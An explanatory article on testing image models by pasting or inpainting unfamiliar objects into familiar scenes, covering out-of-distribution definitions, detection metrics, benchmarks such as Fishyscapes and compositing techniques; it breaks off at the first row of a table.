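# Testing image models by pasting unseen objects into familiar scenes: how to build such tests and how they mislead

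## What a pasted-object test is

A pasted-object test measures how well an image model handles an object that was not in its training images. A researcher cuts the object out of one photograph, pastes it into another that resembles the training images, and examines the model's output. Researchers build these tests for models that label street scenes, read medical images or inspect factory parts.

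*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with a typical case, a street scene with a tiger in it. A semantic segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. The model had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from a car in German cities. Models trained on Cityscapes usually use its 19 evaluation classes, which include road, car and person but not tiger.

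A model of this kind has to divide its probability among its existing classes, so it always assigns a familiar label, even when none fits, and that label may not be a safe one. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wild animal crossing the street that the model labels "road". A car relying on that label would not brake, though it probably would if the model had labelled the animal "pedestrian".

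### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The training set is a sample from a larger population of images, called the training distribution. For Cityscapes, that population is roughly whatever the same cameras would record on German streets. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data in a way the test's designer has specified, for instance by containing an object class absent from training. Most training assumes that the images a model receives in use will come from the same distribution as those it learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a closed-world assumption, and it can fail at any moment on a real street.

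The designer's choice matters in that definition because no natural line separates familiar objects from unseen ones. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) study foreign marks in medical and industrial images. They decline to draw an absolute boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, arguing that this would presuppose a perfect detector. The same problem arises with street scenes. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no sharp boundary between cars and vans, or between vans and rickshaws, and they exclude ambiguous regions from scoring.

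Semantic shift introduces a new class, such as the tiger. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how they look, as when a model trained on daytime streets runs at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. An image can show both shifts at once, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a single change in how an autonomous system operates may cause both.

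Let X be the image and Y its label. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while the set of labels stays the same. They define semantic shift as a change in P(Y), which also changes P(X) because pictures of a new class look new too. Anthony and colleagues instead define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the image, while P(X) stays roughly constant. Yang and colleagues' definition fits a pasted tiger better, because the tiger's pixels are plainly unlike those of a German street.

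Whether an object causes covariate or semantic shift depends on the model's classes as much as on the object. Anthony and colleagues count ink on a photograph of a skin lesion as covariate shift, because the lesion is still either benign or malignant, and those are the only classes. They count ink on a metal nut as semantic shift, because that model sorts nuts by defect and has no class for an inked one. Street-scene tests mostly aim at semantic shift. Chan and colleagues, for example, treat an object as an anomaly only if it fits no training class, so a car in a novel colour does not qualify.

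### The primary model and the detector

The primary model does the main task, such as labelling street scenes or classifying skin lesions. The detector produces an anomaly score, a number that should rise as an image or pixel differs more from the training data. The two may share a network or be completely separate.

The simplest detector needs only the primary model. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the largest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity, so one minus that probability is an anomaly score. They warned against reading the probability as real confidence, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still be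 useful if genuine digits tend to get an even higher top probability.

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, instead trained a separate network to tell street scenes from a collection of more than a million general photographs. When they applied the softmax score to every pixel of a street scene, it rose along class borders, on small objects and in the distance. These are ordinary parts of most training images, so a detector that flags them produces false alarms in every frame.

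Anomaly segmentation gives each pixel a score, producing a map on which a good detector marks the tiger and leaves the road blank. A classifier of whole images needs only one score per image. Anthony and colleagues, for example, test whether a chest X-ray as a whole looks unfamiliar, without locating the foreign object. Their scores also run in the opposite direction, with higher values for more familiar images, so anyone comparing papers has to check the sign.

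### Three measures on ten pixels

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold and flag every pixel that scores above it. Suppose someone pastes a sheep into a street scene and we pick ten pixels from the resulting image, two from the sheep and eight normal. In the table, the threshold drops step by step.

| Threshold just below | Pixel with that score | Sheep pixels flagged | Normal pixels flagged | Precision |
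|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | edge of the kerb | 0 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 0% |
| 0.90 | sheep | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 50% |
| 0.80 | distant car | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 33% |
| 0.70 | sheep | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 50% |
| 0.40 and lower | six pixels of road and wall | 2 of 2 | 3 to 8 of 8 | 40% falling to 20% |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AUPR or AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In practice, one averages the precision at each point where the detector flags another anomalous pixel. Here that happens twice, with precision at 50% both times, so AP is 50%.

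AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The ten pixels make 16 pairs of one anomalous and one normal pixel. The sheep pixel at 0.90 scores higher than seven normal pixels and the one at 0.70 scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 13 out of 16, or 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. With only two sheep pixels, catching 95% means catching both. The threshold that does this also flags two of the eight normal pixels, so FPR95 is 25%. A lower FPR95 is better, unlike AP and AUROC, where higher is better.

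If each normal pixel is replaced with a hundred copies of itself, AUROC stays at 81% and FPR95 at 25%, but AP falls to about 1%, because a hundred false alarms now rank above the first sheep pixel and another hundred rank between the first and the second. Anomalous pixels are similarly rare in real tests. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which for Blum and colleagues was 2.5% on Cityscapes images with pasted objects and 0.3% on photographs of real road hazards. An AP of 10% would therefore mean something quite different on each. Blum and colleagues rank detectors by AP because of this imbalance, and they also report FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

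The calculations above treat the anomaly as the positive class, meaning the class to be found, but some papers do the reverse. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, sets the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass as normal, then counts the OOD images that also pass. On the ten pixels this gives 100% instead of 25%, because a threshold that passes all the normal pixels, including the kerb, also passes both sheep pixels. Making the normal pixels the positive class also changes AP, from 50% to 96%, but AUROC stays the same, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. A large gap between two papers' "FPR95" figures may therefore come from their definitions rather than their detectors.

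### Why researchers insert objects

Real anomalies would make a more convincing test than pasted ones, but it is hard to collect enough of them. De Jorge and colleagues describe unusual objects as following a long-tailed distribution, meaning that there are very many kinds and each is rare. Collecting and labelling images of them is slow and sometimes hazardous, for example if a horse has to be released onto a motorway. Bevandić and colleagues selected real images with animals from Vistas, a large and varied collection of street scenes, but said they pasted animals into scenes because there were few such images.

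Pasting an object also produces its label, because the object's known outline gives the exact mask of the anomaly. In an ordinary photograph, somebody has to draw the outline by hand, and Chan and colleagues had at least three people review every labelled image.

For finding out why a detector fails, though, the main advantage of pasting is control. The background has the same camera and streets as the training set, and the experimenter can add, remove or move the object without changing anything else. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, slid a cut-out object across a scene in steps of ten pixels and typically got about a thousand test images from one pair of photographs. Anthony and colleagues placed plain squares covering 1% of the image at random positions on chest X-rays. This let them vary how closely a foreign object resembles the part of the image that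 the primary model relies on, which they could not have done with a collection of real pacemakers. They did not intend the squares to look like anything a hospital would encounter.

Researchers can also get an unfamiliar object into a scene without pasting it. They can photograph real objects in place, as Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues did in *Lost and Found* (2016) with pallets, balls and other lost cargo on real roads, but this limits the range of objects. They can take photographs from the web, as Chan and colleagues did for a set of 100 images, but the cameras and landscapes then differ from those of the training set. They can also simulate the whole street, which gives the object the right lighting but requires a 3D model of everything and makes the familiar parts of the scene look artificial too.

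### A short history

Pinggera and colleagues built the earliest of these datasets, Lost and Found, by staging 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings and annotating 2,104 video frames. In 2018 Bevandić and colleagues pasted animals into street scenes, and Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects between everyday photographs, in one case putting an elephant in a living room. Rosenfeld's detectors had been trained to recognise elephants, so only the setting was unfamiliar. In 2019 Blum and colleagues released Fishyscapes, which combines pasted objects with relabelled images from Lost and Found. They present it as the first public benchmark for pixel-level uncertainty in segmentation. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) still lists both datasets among the widely used tests. Some later tests used image generators. In 2024 de Jorge and colleagues used Stable Diffusion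 to draw an object directly into a chosen region of the scene, so the object is inpainted rather than pasted. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) used the same generator to build a dataset of objects that either suit their surroundings or clash with them in location, size or the objects nearby. In 2026 Anthony and colleagues sorted foreign marks in 11,355 images from public datasets by colour and tested 40 detection methods to measure how much colour affects detection.

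### Two meanings of "artefact"

Researchers in this field use the word "artefact" for two different things. Bevandić and colleagues worry about resizing artefacts, which are marks left by editing. A detector might find a pasted animal by the traces of its enlargement rather than by the animal itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues have a similar concern about the abrupt edge around a cut-out object, which may be unlike any edge in the training images. But Anthony and colleagues use the word for ink, colour charts, rulers and pacemakers, which are part of what the image shows.

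This confusion can reverse how a result is interpreted. A detector that responds to ink on a skin photograph is working as intended, but one that responds to the blur around a pasted cow scores well for the wrong reason, and its score will not predict how well it detects real cows. From here on, "artefact" means a visible foreign item or mark in the image content, and "insertion trace" means a mark left by the editing itself, such as a hard edge, resampling blur, mismatched noise or colour, or texture produced by a generative model.

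## Deciding what the test should measure

Pasting an object into a street scene can test three things: whether the detector flags the object, whether the primary model still labels the street around it correctly, and whether a model recognises an object away from its usual surroundings. Each test needs its own correct answer and its own comparison image.

### Three questions about an edited image

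Testing whether the detector responds to a pasted sheep means recording the anomaly score of every pixel, which should be high only on the sheep. Those scores need to be compared with scores for the same scene without the sheep, because a dark patch of road may already have scored high. A paste control, made by pasting in a familiar object the same way, then shows how much the detector reacts to the pasting itself.

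The test should also record the labels that the primary model gives to the pixels outside the sheep. These should match the true labels, because a sheep on the road does not change what the pavement behind it is. The comparison is again with the untouched scene, so a pixel counts against the model only if it was labelled correctly there and wrongly after the edit. Recording the model's confidence is also useful, because a foreign mark can raise a classifier's confidence without changing its answer.

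A test of how surroundings affect recognition needs an object from a class the model was trained on. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a car pasted onto a flight of steps would work, but a sheep would not, because Cityscapes has no sheep class. The tester records the model's label for the car, which should be "car", and compares it with the label for the same cut-out pasted in the same way onto a road. The car's original photograph is a poor comparison because pasting also changes the car's edges and often its size.

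The models can succeed on one measure and fail on another in the same image. Suppose the detector gives the whole sheep a high anomaly score, but adding the sheep makes the primary model label the pavement beside it as road. A car relying on those labels might swerve onto the pavement to avoid the sheep. In another image, the primary model might still label the street correctly while the detector gives the sheep the same low anomaly score as the road. A single score averaged over the two images would hide both failures.

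### The Elephant in the Room

The 2018 experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues covered the rest of the scene and unusual surroundings. They tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise and label it with a class name and a confidence. Despite its name, an object detector counts as a primary model here, because it produces no anomaly score.

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each test, the researchers picked two photographs at random, copied an object from one along its outline and placed it in the other, changing no other pixels. They called this transplanting. They slid the object across the scene, always keeping it inside the frame. They threw out pairs in which the object was too large to move much, or so small that only its context could identify it. They compared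 the boxes on each edited image with those on the original photograph.

They ran five object detectors, all trained on COCO. Mean average precision across COCO's classes ranged from 21% for the weakest to 43% for the strongest, a Faster R-CNN model that was among the best available at the time.

When researchers moved a pasted elephant around an image of a living room, the Faster R-CNN model missed it in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. The model's detections of other objects also changed. In some positions it no longer detected a cup or a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. The two kinds of failure did not always occur together. In one position the model missed the elephant, but the researchers list no change to the other objects. In another it missed the book, but they do not list the elephant as missed or misnamed.

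In another scene, a pasted keyboard partly covered a hot dog, which the same model then labelled as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, the model labelled another hot dog a teddy bear. In a preliminary check on a couple of images, Google's image-analysis service read the text on a sign differently depending on where the keyboard was, even though it was far from the sign.

These examples do not show how often such errors happen, partly because the researchers ranked images by how many new classes appeared and displayed a handful. For a rate, they took 29 images, moved the object in steps of five pixels, and matched the boxes before and after the edit. Their score for each position is

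S = (sum of the overlaps between matched boxes) / max(n − 1, m),

where m is the number of boxes before the edit and n the number after it. Subtracting one allows for the transplanted object's own box. Suppose a room has four boxes at first. After the edit, the model finds the elephant and three of the original objects, with their boxes exactly as before, but loses the cup. Then S is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75.

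The researchers called a position "affected" if S fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, 20.6% of positions were affected, but the figure was only 4.5% when they left out positions where the object covered part of an original box. Much of the damage therefore occurred where the object covered something, which would make detection harder for any model. But a threshold of 0.5 is lenient, and the lost cup would not count as affected. At 0.95 it would, and 9% of positions were affected even without any covering, though that figure includes cases where the boxes only shifted slightly. All these rates concern the original objects, and the researchers give no rate for how often the model missed the transplanted object or gave it a different label.

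#### Why it might happen

Rosenfeld and colleagues offered several explanations besides covering and the abrupt edges of the cut-out. Neural networks that shrink an image as they process it can respond differently when an object moves by a few pixels. Some combinations, such as an elephant with books, may never have occurred in training. Errors can also spread across the image through non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step in which an object detector drops any box that overlaps a stronger one. If the elephant weakens one box, a second box that the first used to suppress may survive and suppress a third.

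They favoured feature interference as the explanation. An object detector names an object using features from a rectangular region, which includes some background, and those features also draw on pixels outside the rectangle. They tested this on one photograph, in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. Blanking the background pixels inside the box as well changed the label to "cat", and then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". The surroundings affected the label in this case, but one example cannot establish that the same thing caused most of the other errors.

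The study also does not show that unusual surroundings caused the errors. The researchers copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, so that object and scene already belonged together, and errors still appeared. For example, a model labeled a copied cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television. The researchers ran this control on only four randomly picked images and reported no error rate, so it cannot separate the effect of the scene from that of cutting and pasting.

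And because every transplanted object belonged to a class in COCO, the experiments say nothing about unknown classes.

### Out-of-place objects in later models

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, make the comparison that was missing in 2018. They removed the objects from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, filled the holes with an inpainting model and pasted objects from other classes onto the 1,137 backgrounds. For each background, they ranked the object classes by their distance from the original object's class. In a classifier's last layer, each class i has a list of weights u_i. The distance between classes i and j is 1 − cos(u_i, u_j), which is small when their weights point in similar directions. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

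Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched to the worst-matched backgrounds. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so pasting alone cannot explain the fall. Models were even more accurate on the original photographs, but Bersch and colleagues warn against adding that gap to the effect of context, because rescaling and pasting may also reduce accuracy. The fall remained after they accounted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, for abrupt edges. They could not fully rule out that distant classes also match the background's appearance less well.

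The result depends on how distance is measured. Ranking classes by a dictionary's hierarchy or by the similarity of their names produced curves with different shapes. With some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, recognition even became easier as the mismatch grew. A test with only one "usual" and one "unusual" scene per object could easily miss this.

Some evidence also supports the idea of interference. In one model that processes an image as a grid of patches, Bersch and colleagues found wrong answers in which many patches pointed to the right class. A rule for choosing between the model's top two answers corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. They chose the rule using the same images, so it would probably do less well on new ones, but the result shows that the model had often detected the object even though its final answer was wrong.

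#### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models, each with at most about seven billion parameters, by asking them to name the object in a marked region of a COCO scene. In some scenes, the researchers had replaced the original object with an inpainted one.

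| Object in the marked region | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original object | 80% |
| Inpainted object of the same class | 80% |
| Inpainted object of another class, closely related to the scene | 50% |
| Inpainted object of another class, moderately or barely related to the scene | 40% |

Ten points is a better estimate of the effect of mismatched surroundings than the full drop from 80% to 40%, because the other 30 points are lost even when the new object suits the scene. The replacements came from a separate list of objects, and some may be harder to draw or name.

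Merlo and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding visual noise to the images. The more noise they put over the surroundings, the better the models named objects that did not belong there. When they put moderate noise over the object, accuracy was still about 50% for the original object and for a redrawn one of the same class, but close to zero for replacements from other classes. The models were apparently guessing from the scene, so a correct name in a familiar scene is weak evidence that a model recognised the object itself. The smallest model showed similar effects of context on VISIONS, a set of photographs of real objects that people had placed in rooms, so inpainting is unlikely to be the whole cause.

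Anyone choosing a ready-made dataset should check how it determines which objects are out of place. Merlo and colleagues graded each object by how closely its name relates to the name of the scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* is much larger, with 97,722 images, but its labels come from a vision-language model that may have learned the same associations between objects and scenes as the models under test.

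In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) avoided insertion traces by using unedited COCO photographs and choosing which objects to ask about. Half of their 2,000 questions concern an object that is present but unexpected, such as a train in an office, and half concern one that is absent but likely, such as a ball on a baseball field. GPT-5 recognised 71% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones as present. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, did about as well, with 75% and 15%.

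Unexpected objects may also be small or half hidden. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's recall in their test with its recall on objects of similar size in an older test, where the objects suit their scenes. Recall was 10 points lower in their test for both large objects (84% against 94%) and small ones (68% against 78%), so size does not account for the whole gap. However, they had used GPT-5 to pick the unexpected objects from lists of names, which may have made the questions particularly hard for it. Training Qwen3-VL on 600 similar questions cut its false reports from 15% to 10%, but raised its recognition of unexpected objects only from 75% to 76%.

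With these models, the wording of the question affects what the test measures. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs and, separately, to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but nearly always did when describing the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 54% of its rib-counting replies.

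Shin compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task overlook something in plain view. But a model that counts ribs without mentioning the star has followed its instructions, and it may still have detected the star. To measure whether a model notices the object, a tester has to ask an open question. Open questions invite false reports, so the test must also include images with nothing pasted on them. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of those images.

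This is a small study. Two of the 12 images were duplicates and two were not X-rays. The two models that graded the replies were among the four tested. Shin tried newer flagship models only on written cases, where they differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned a dangerous finding that nobody had asked about, while GPT-5 never did in its valid replies. The image results may not carry over to newer models.

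### Changing the background instead

A researcher can also keep the object familiar and change the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing cut-out birds on photographs of land or water. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% but an accuracy of only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. Researchers still use Waterbirds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

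Waterbirds tests what a model learns from a biased training set. The Backgrounds Challenge is more suitable for testing a model that already exists. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, and then onto one from a random class. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds. Both sets of images were cut and pasted in the same way, so the gap measures reliance on the background rather than sensitivity to editing.

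### Matching the test to the conclusion

| Question | Inserted content | Comparison image | Valid conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the detector notice a foreign object? | An object of a class absent from training | The same scene without the object, and a paste control | The detector separates this kind of object from familiar content, if it scores the object well above both comparisons |
| Does the primary model still handle the rest of the scene? | Any object, as long as the scored parts of the scene stay visible | The same scene without the object; a paste control shows whether any insertion would do the same | The insertion disturbs the model elsewhere in the image, if correct labels outside the object become wrong |
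| Does the model depend on an object's usual surroundings? | An object of a trained class, in an unusual scene | The same object, inserted in the same way into a usual scene | The model relies on context to recognise trained classes, if accuracy is lower in the unusual scene; nothing follows about unknown classes |
| Does the model use the background as a clue to the class? | A familiar object on a background from a random class | The same object on another background from its own class, with the same editing | The gap in accuracy measures reliance on the background |

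## Choosing the objects and putting them into the scene

A test of whether a detector can detect foreign objects works only if those objects were absent from its training data. Comparing two lists of class names does not establish this, because the training images can contain objects that the model has no class for.

### Objects the model has not met

Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static, the fixed set of pasted images in their benchmark, by putting objects from Pascal VOC into Cityscapes validation images. Pascal VOC is a public collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Blum and colleagues used 12 of its classes that Cityscapes does not have: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor.

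An object can still be present in the training images without a label. Cityscapes marks everything outside its evaluation classes as "void", and training normally leaves those pixels out of the loss. If a dog appears on the pavement in a training photograph, the network processes it but isn't trained to label it. Blum and colleagues saw the limited variety of Cityscapes as an advantage because it helped them make sure that the scenes contained none of the pasted objects.

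Other choices of object are less certain to be unseen. For their inpainting method, POC, de Jorge and colleagues listed 25 anomalies that could plausibly appear on a road. The list includes pushchairs, wheelie bins and rubbish bags, which are common on German streets, so a model trained on Cityscapes has probably seen some of them as unlabelled background, or "void". This matters most for detectors that learn from void pixels, such as one that Blum and colleagues trained with void as an extra class.

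A tester who can retrain the primary model has the stronger option of withholding some classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) did this in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* with BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies and removed every image containing one from the training and validation sets. They then had 6,280 images for training and 810 test images with real anomalies, though these anomalies were of only three kinds.

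The same researchers also built StreetHazards, a simulated dataset. When choosing anomalies, they left out 3D models of things that already occur in the simulator, such as playground equipment and trees. But one of the 12 training classes is "vehicle", and the anomalies include motorcycles, fire engines and dump trucks. A detector that gives a fire engine a low anomaly score because it looks like a vehicle is arguably right, but the test counts this as a miss.

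Pretraining is harder to deal with. Most primary models start from a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog. The finished street-scene model has no dog class, but its early layers may respond strongly to dogs. In a separate experiment on whole images, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing 20 classes, including dolphins, octopuses and croissants, that were not among the ImageNet classes used for pretraining. Street-scene testers can rarely do the same, because the animals most likely to run into a road are in ImageNet too. If the pretraining images came from the open web, they will include almost every ordinary object. A tester can at least state what the pretraining data contained and avoid calling the objects "never seen".

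The last kind of overlap comes from outlier exposure, or training a detector on examples labelled as anomalous. De Jorge and colleagues describe the usual method for street scenes, which is to cut objects of non-Cityscapes classes out of COCO images and paste them into Cityscapes images. All 12 classes in Fishyscapes Static are also COCO classes, so a detector trained this way has already been trained on some of the test's combinations, such as cows pasted into German streets. Its score may be useful, but it does not measure the response to an unknown class. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar objection to Lost and Found, where researchers may train on many of the obstacles and only nine of the test objects are new.

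### Why part of the test has to stay hidden

Publishing test objects makes it possible to train on them, even if nobody does at first. Blum and colleagues explain the problem with two possible detectors. One separates the public training images from anything else, and the other separates them only from the public anomalies. Both will score well on those anomalies, so they can't be distinguished by those results, but only the first would help on a real road, because the second has overfitted to the benchmark.

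The researchers released only 30 images of Fishyscapes Static, with their masks, and kept 1,000 hidden, because a larger public set would let a detector learn how they size, place and adjust their cut-outs. The public and hidden images use different individual objects from Pascal. The researchers meant the public images for tuning a detector's settings and asked developers not to train on them. Developers submit a program, which the benchmark's operators run on the hidden images.

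Another part of the benchmark, Fishyscapes Web, gets new objects every three months. A script searches the web by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and the researchers paste these onto Cityscapes scenes. They then run all previously submitted programs on these images, which did not exist when the developers finished the programs. The fixed sets remain useful for comparing programs submitted in different years.

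Anybody can download the Cityscapes backgrounds, even if the anomalies are kept hidden. Someone could therefore cheat with a program that looks up the original photograph and subtracts it from the test image, which would reveal the pasted object without a detector. To prevent this, Blum and colleagues added synthetic fog to the original scene in a random selection of images. But if the fog covers the street and not the pasted cow, the cow's clarity is itself a trace of the insertion.

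A small public set also predicts the final score poorly. With the same settings, one of Blum and colleagues' own detectors had an AP of 39% on the 30 public images and 55% on the hidden ones. They found that the ranking of detectors mostly stayed the same and that different random versions of the public set led to the same choice of settings, so the 30 images are still good enough for choosing settings.

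An internal test at a company or hospital can copy most of this without a public server. The tester should split the material by object, so that the same cow never appears in both halves, and someone other than the detector's developer should keep the test half. Each score reported to the developer still reveals a little about the hidden objects, so it is worth replacing some of them from time to time.

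### Size and position

Blum and colleagues discarded Pascal objects that were cut off by the edge of the photograph or too small to see. They gave each of the others a random size and position, keeping it off the visible part of the car carrying the camera. They placed mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. They set no further limits because they wanted every pixel to have a similar chance of being anomalous. If all the objects stood on the road, a detector could improve its results by giving the road higher anomaly scores than the sky, regardless of what was on the road.

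Many of the scenes made this way are absurd. A sheep may hang in front of a third-floor window, or be larger than the bus next to it. This is acceptable if the test is meant to measure whether the detector recognises unfamiliar texture and shape, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to predict performance on a road. A floating sheep is anomalous in more ways than a standing one, and the detector may be responding to its position.

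Getting the size right takes one line of geometry. On a flat road, with a level camera at height c, an object of real height h whose base appears y pixels below the horizon has an apparent height of

height in pixels = (h / c) × y.

If the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and a pasted dog is meant to be 0.6 metres tall, the dog's height in the image should be half the distance from its paws to the horizon. It should be 50 pixels tall if its paws are 100 pixels below the horizon, and 150 pixels tall if they are 300 pixels below. A tester who chooses positions at random can still use this rule to set the size.

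De Jorge and colleagues tested whether a plausible position makes an inpainted object look more realistic. They showed people pairs of images, one with an object on the road (the guided position) and one with the object at a random position, and asked which looked more realistic. People preferred the guided position in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the other 39%. Excluding the unclear cases, about 70% favoured the guided position. The effect is probably weaker than it would be in other scenes, because road fills so much of a Cityscapes image that a random position is often plausible too. The generator also drew the object differently at each position, so the preferences may partly reflect differences in the objects themselves. The researchers don't report how many people took part or how many pairs they saw, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages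 are.

Pasting objects in realistic positions brings back the problem that Blum and colleagues were avoiding, because a detector can score better by favouring the road. A tester who restricts anomalies to the road should also put the familiar objects of the paste control there, at the same sizes. A detector that gives high anomaly scores to anything on the road will then raise false alarms on the pasted cars.

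### Copying the pixels

The basic operation is called compositing. A mask M has the value 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. For every pixel, with O for the object's photograph and S for the scene,

new image = M × O + (1 − M) × S.

The composite image takes the object's pixels where the mask is one and the scene's pixels where it is zero. If the mask has only these two values, the object ends abruptly from one pixel to the next. Edges in real photographs are rarely this sharp, because a lens blurs them slightly and a pixel on the outline collects light from both the object and the background.

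Feathering imitates this by letting the mask fall gradually from 1 to 0 across the outline. If a sheep has a brightness of 180, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road has a brightness of 80, then a pixel where the mask is 0.25 gets a brightness of 0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 80 = 105. Two pixels further in, where the mask might be 0.75, the brightness is 155.

Feathering cannot remove background color from the edge pixels of a cut-out. The outermost pixels of a sheep photographed in a meadow contain some green, which shows up as a thin rim when the sheep is pasted onto grey asphalt. Shrinking the mask by a pixel or two removes most of the rim, but also loses fine details such as ears and legs.

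#### Matching the object to the camera

A cut-out also keeps the light, colours and sharpness of its original photograph. For Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues adjusted these after smoothing the mask's border. They moved the object's brightness towards the average of the pixels it would cover, shifted its colours towards the scene's colour distribution, and added colour noise. In June 2019 they added blur radiating from the centre of the image, as from a moving car; blur that depends on the object's position, to imitate depth; and a glow like that of overexposure. These additions sharply lowered the scores of some detectors, which suggests that their earlier scores were partly due to the pasting.

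Each correction also changes the object. Suppose the sheep's average brightness is 180 and that of the road beneath it is 80. Moving the sheep's brightness halfway towards the road's brings it to 130, which turns a white sheep grey. This removes a mismatch in exposure, but also some of the contrast that a detector could fairly have used to find a real white sheep. When both photographs contain things of known colour, such as road markings or white walls, it is safer to estimate the difference in exposure from those.

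None of these steps corrects the direction of the light or the camera angle, or adds a shadow. Blum and colleagues took their corrections from earlier work that inserted 3D models into street scenes, but had to omit the steps for shadows and lighting because a flat cut-out has no 3D shape. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the result with a Fishyscapes image on which they drew arrows by hand to show where the light comes from, and the arrows on the pasted object and on the street point in different directions. They argue that such clues, together with edge effects and odd orientations, make the task trivial. The first Fishyscapes results do not support calling it trivial, since the best detector reached an AP of only 62% on the Static set. But a detector can use a clue without finding every object, so the objection is still a reason to test whether detectors rely on such clues.

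#### Poisson blending

Poisson blending removes the visible seam by changing the whole object. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels within the object and forces its border to match the scene. Let Ω be the region that the object fills. The new image I has to satisfy

∇²I = ∇²O inside Ω, with I = S on the border of Ω.

The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian, which measures how far a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. The first condition preserves the object's texture and the second sets the colours at its edge. The solution is the original object plus a smooth correction, which equals S − O on the border and spreads inwards. If S − O is the same all round the border, the correction equals that value everywhere.

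This is why the method can alter an object's colour. Suppose a brown dog with red, green and blue values of (150, 100, 60) is cut out with a narrow margin of grass at (80, 140, 60) and pasted onto a road at (100, 100, 100). The method has to add (+20, −40, +40) to the grass at the border to match the road. It adds the same amounts to the dog, which becomes dark pink at (170, 60, 100).

Cutting the dog out more tightly does not help, because the border then runs along its fur and the correction turns brown into grey across the whole animal. The dog takes on the colour of the road and keeps only the texture of its coat. Even a driver would barely see the dog that the detector misses.

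In *DeePaste*, Kassel and Werman (2021) found that Poisson blending often hid large parts of the objects they pasted into training images. They were training a detector to find 11 particular grocery products in photographs of kitchens. They built versions of the training set that differed in how they pasted the products, trained a detector on each, and tested all the detectors on the same 6,728 real images.

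| Treatment of the border in the training images | Mean average precision on real images |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
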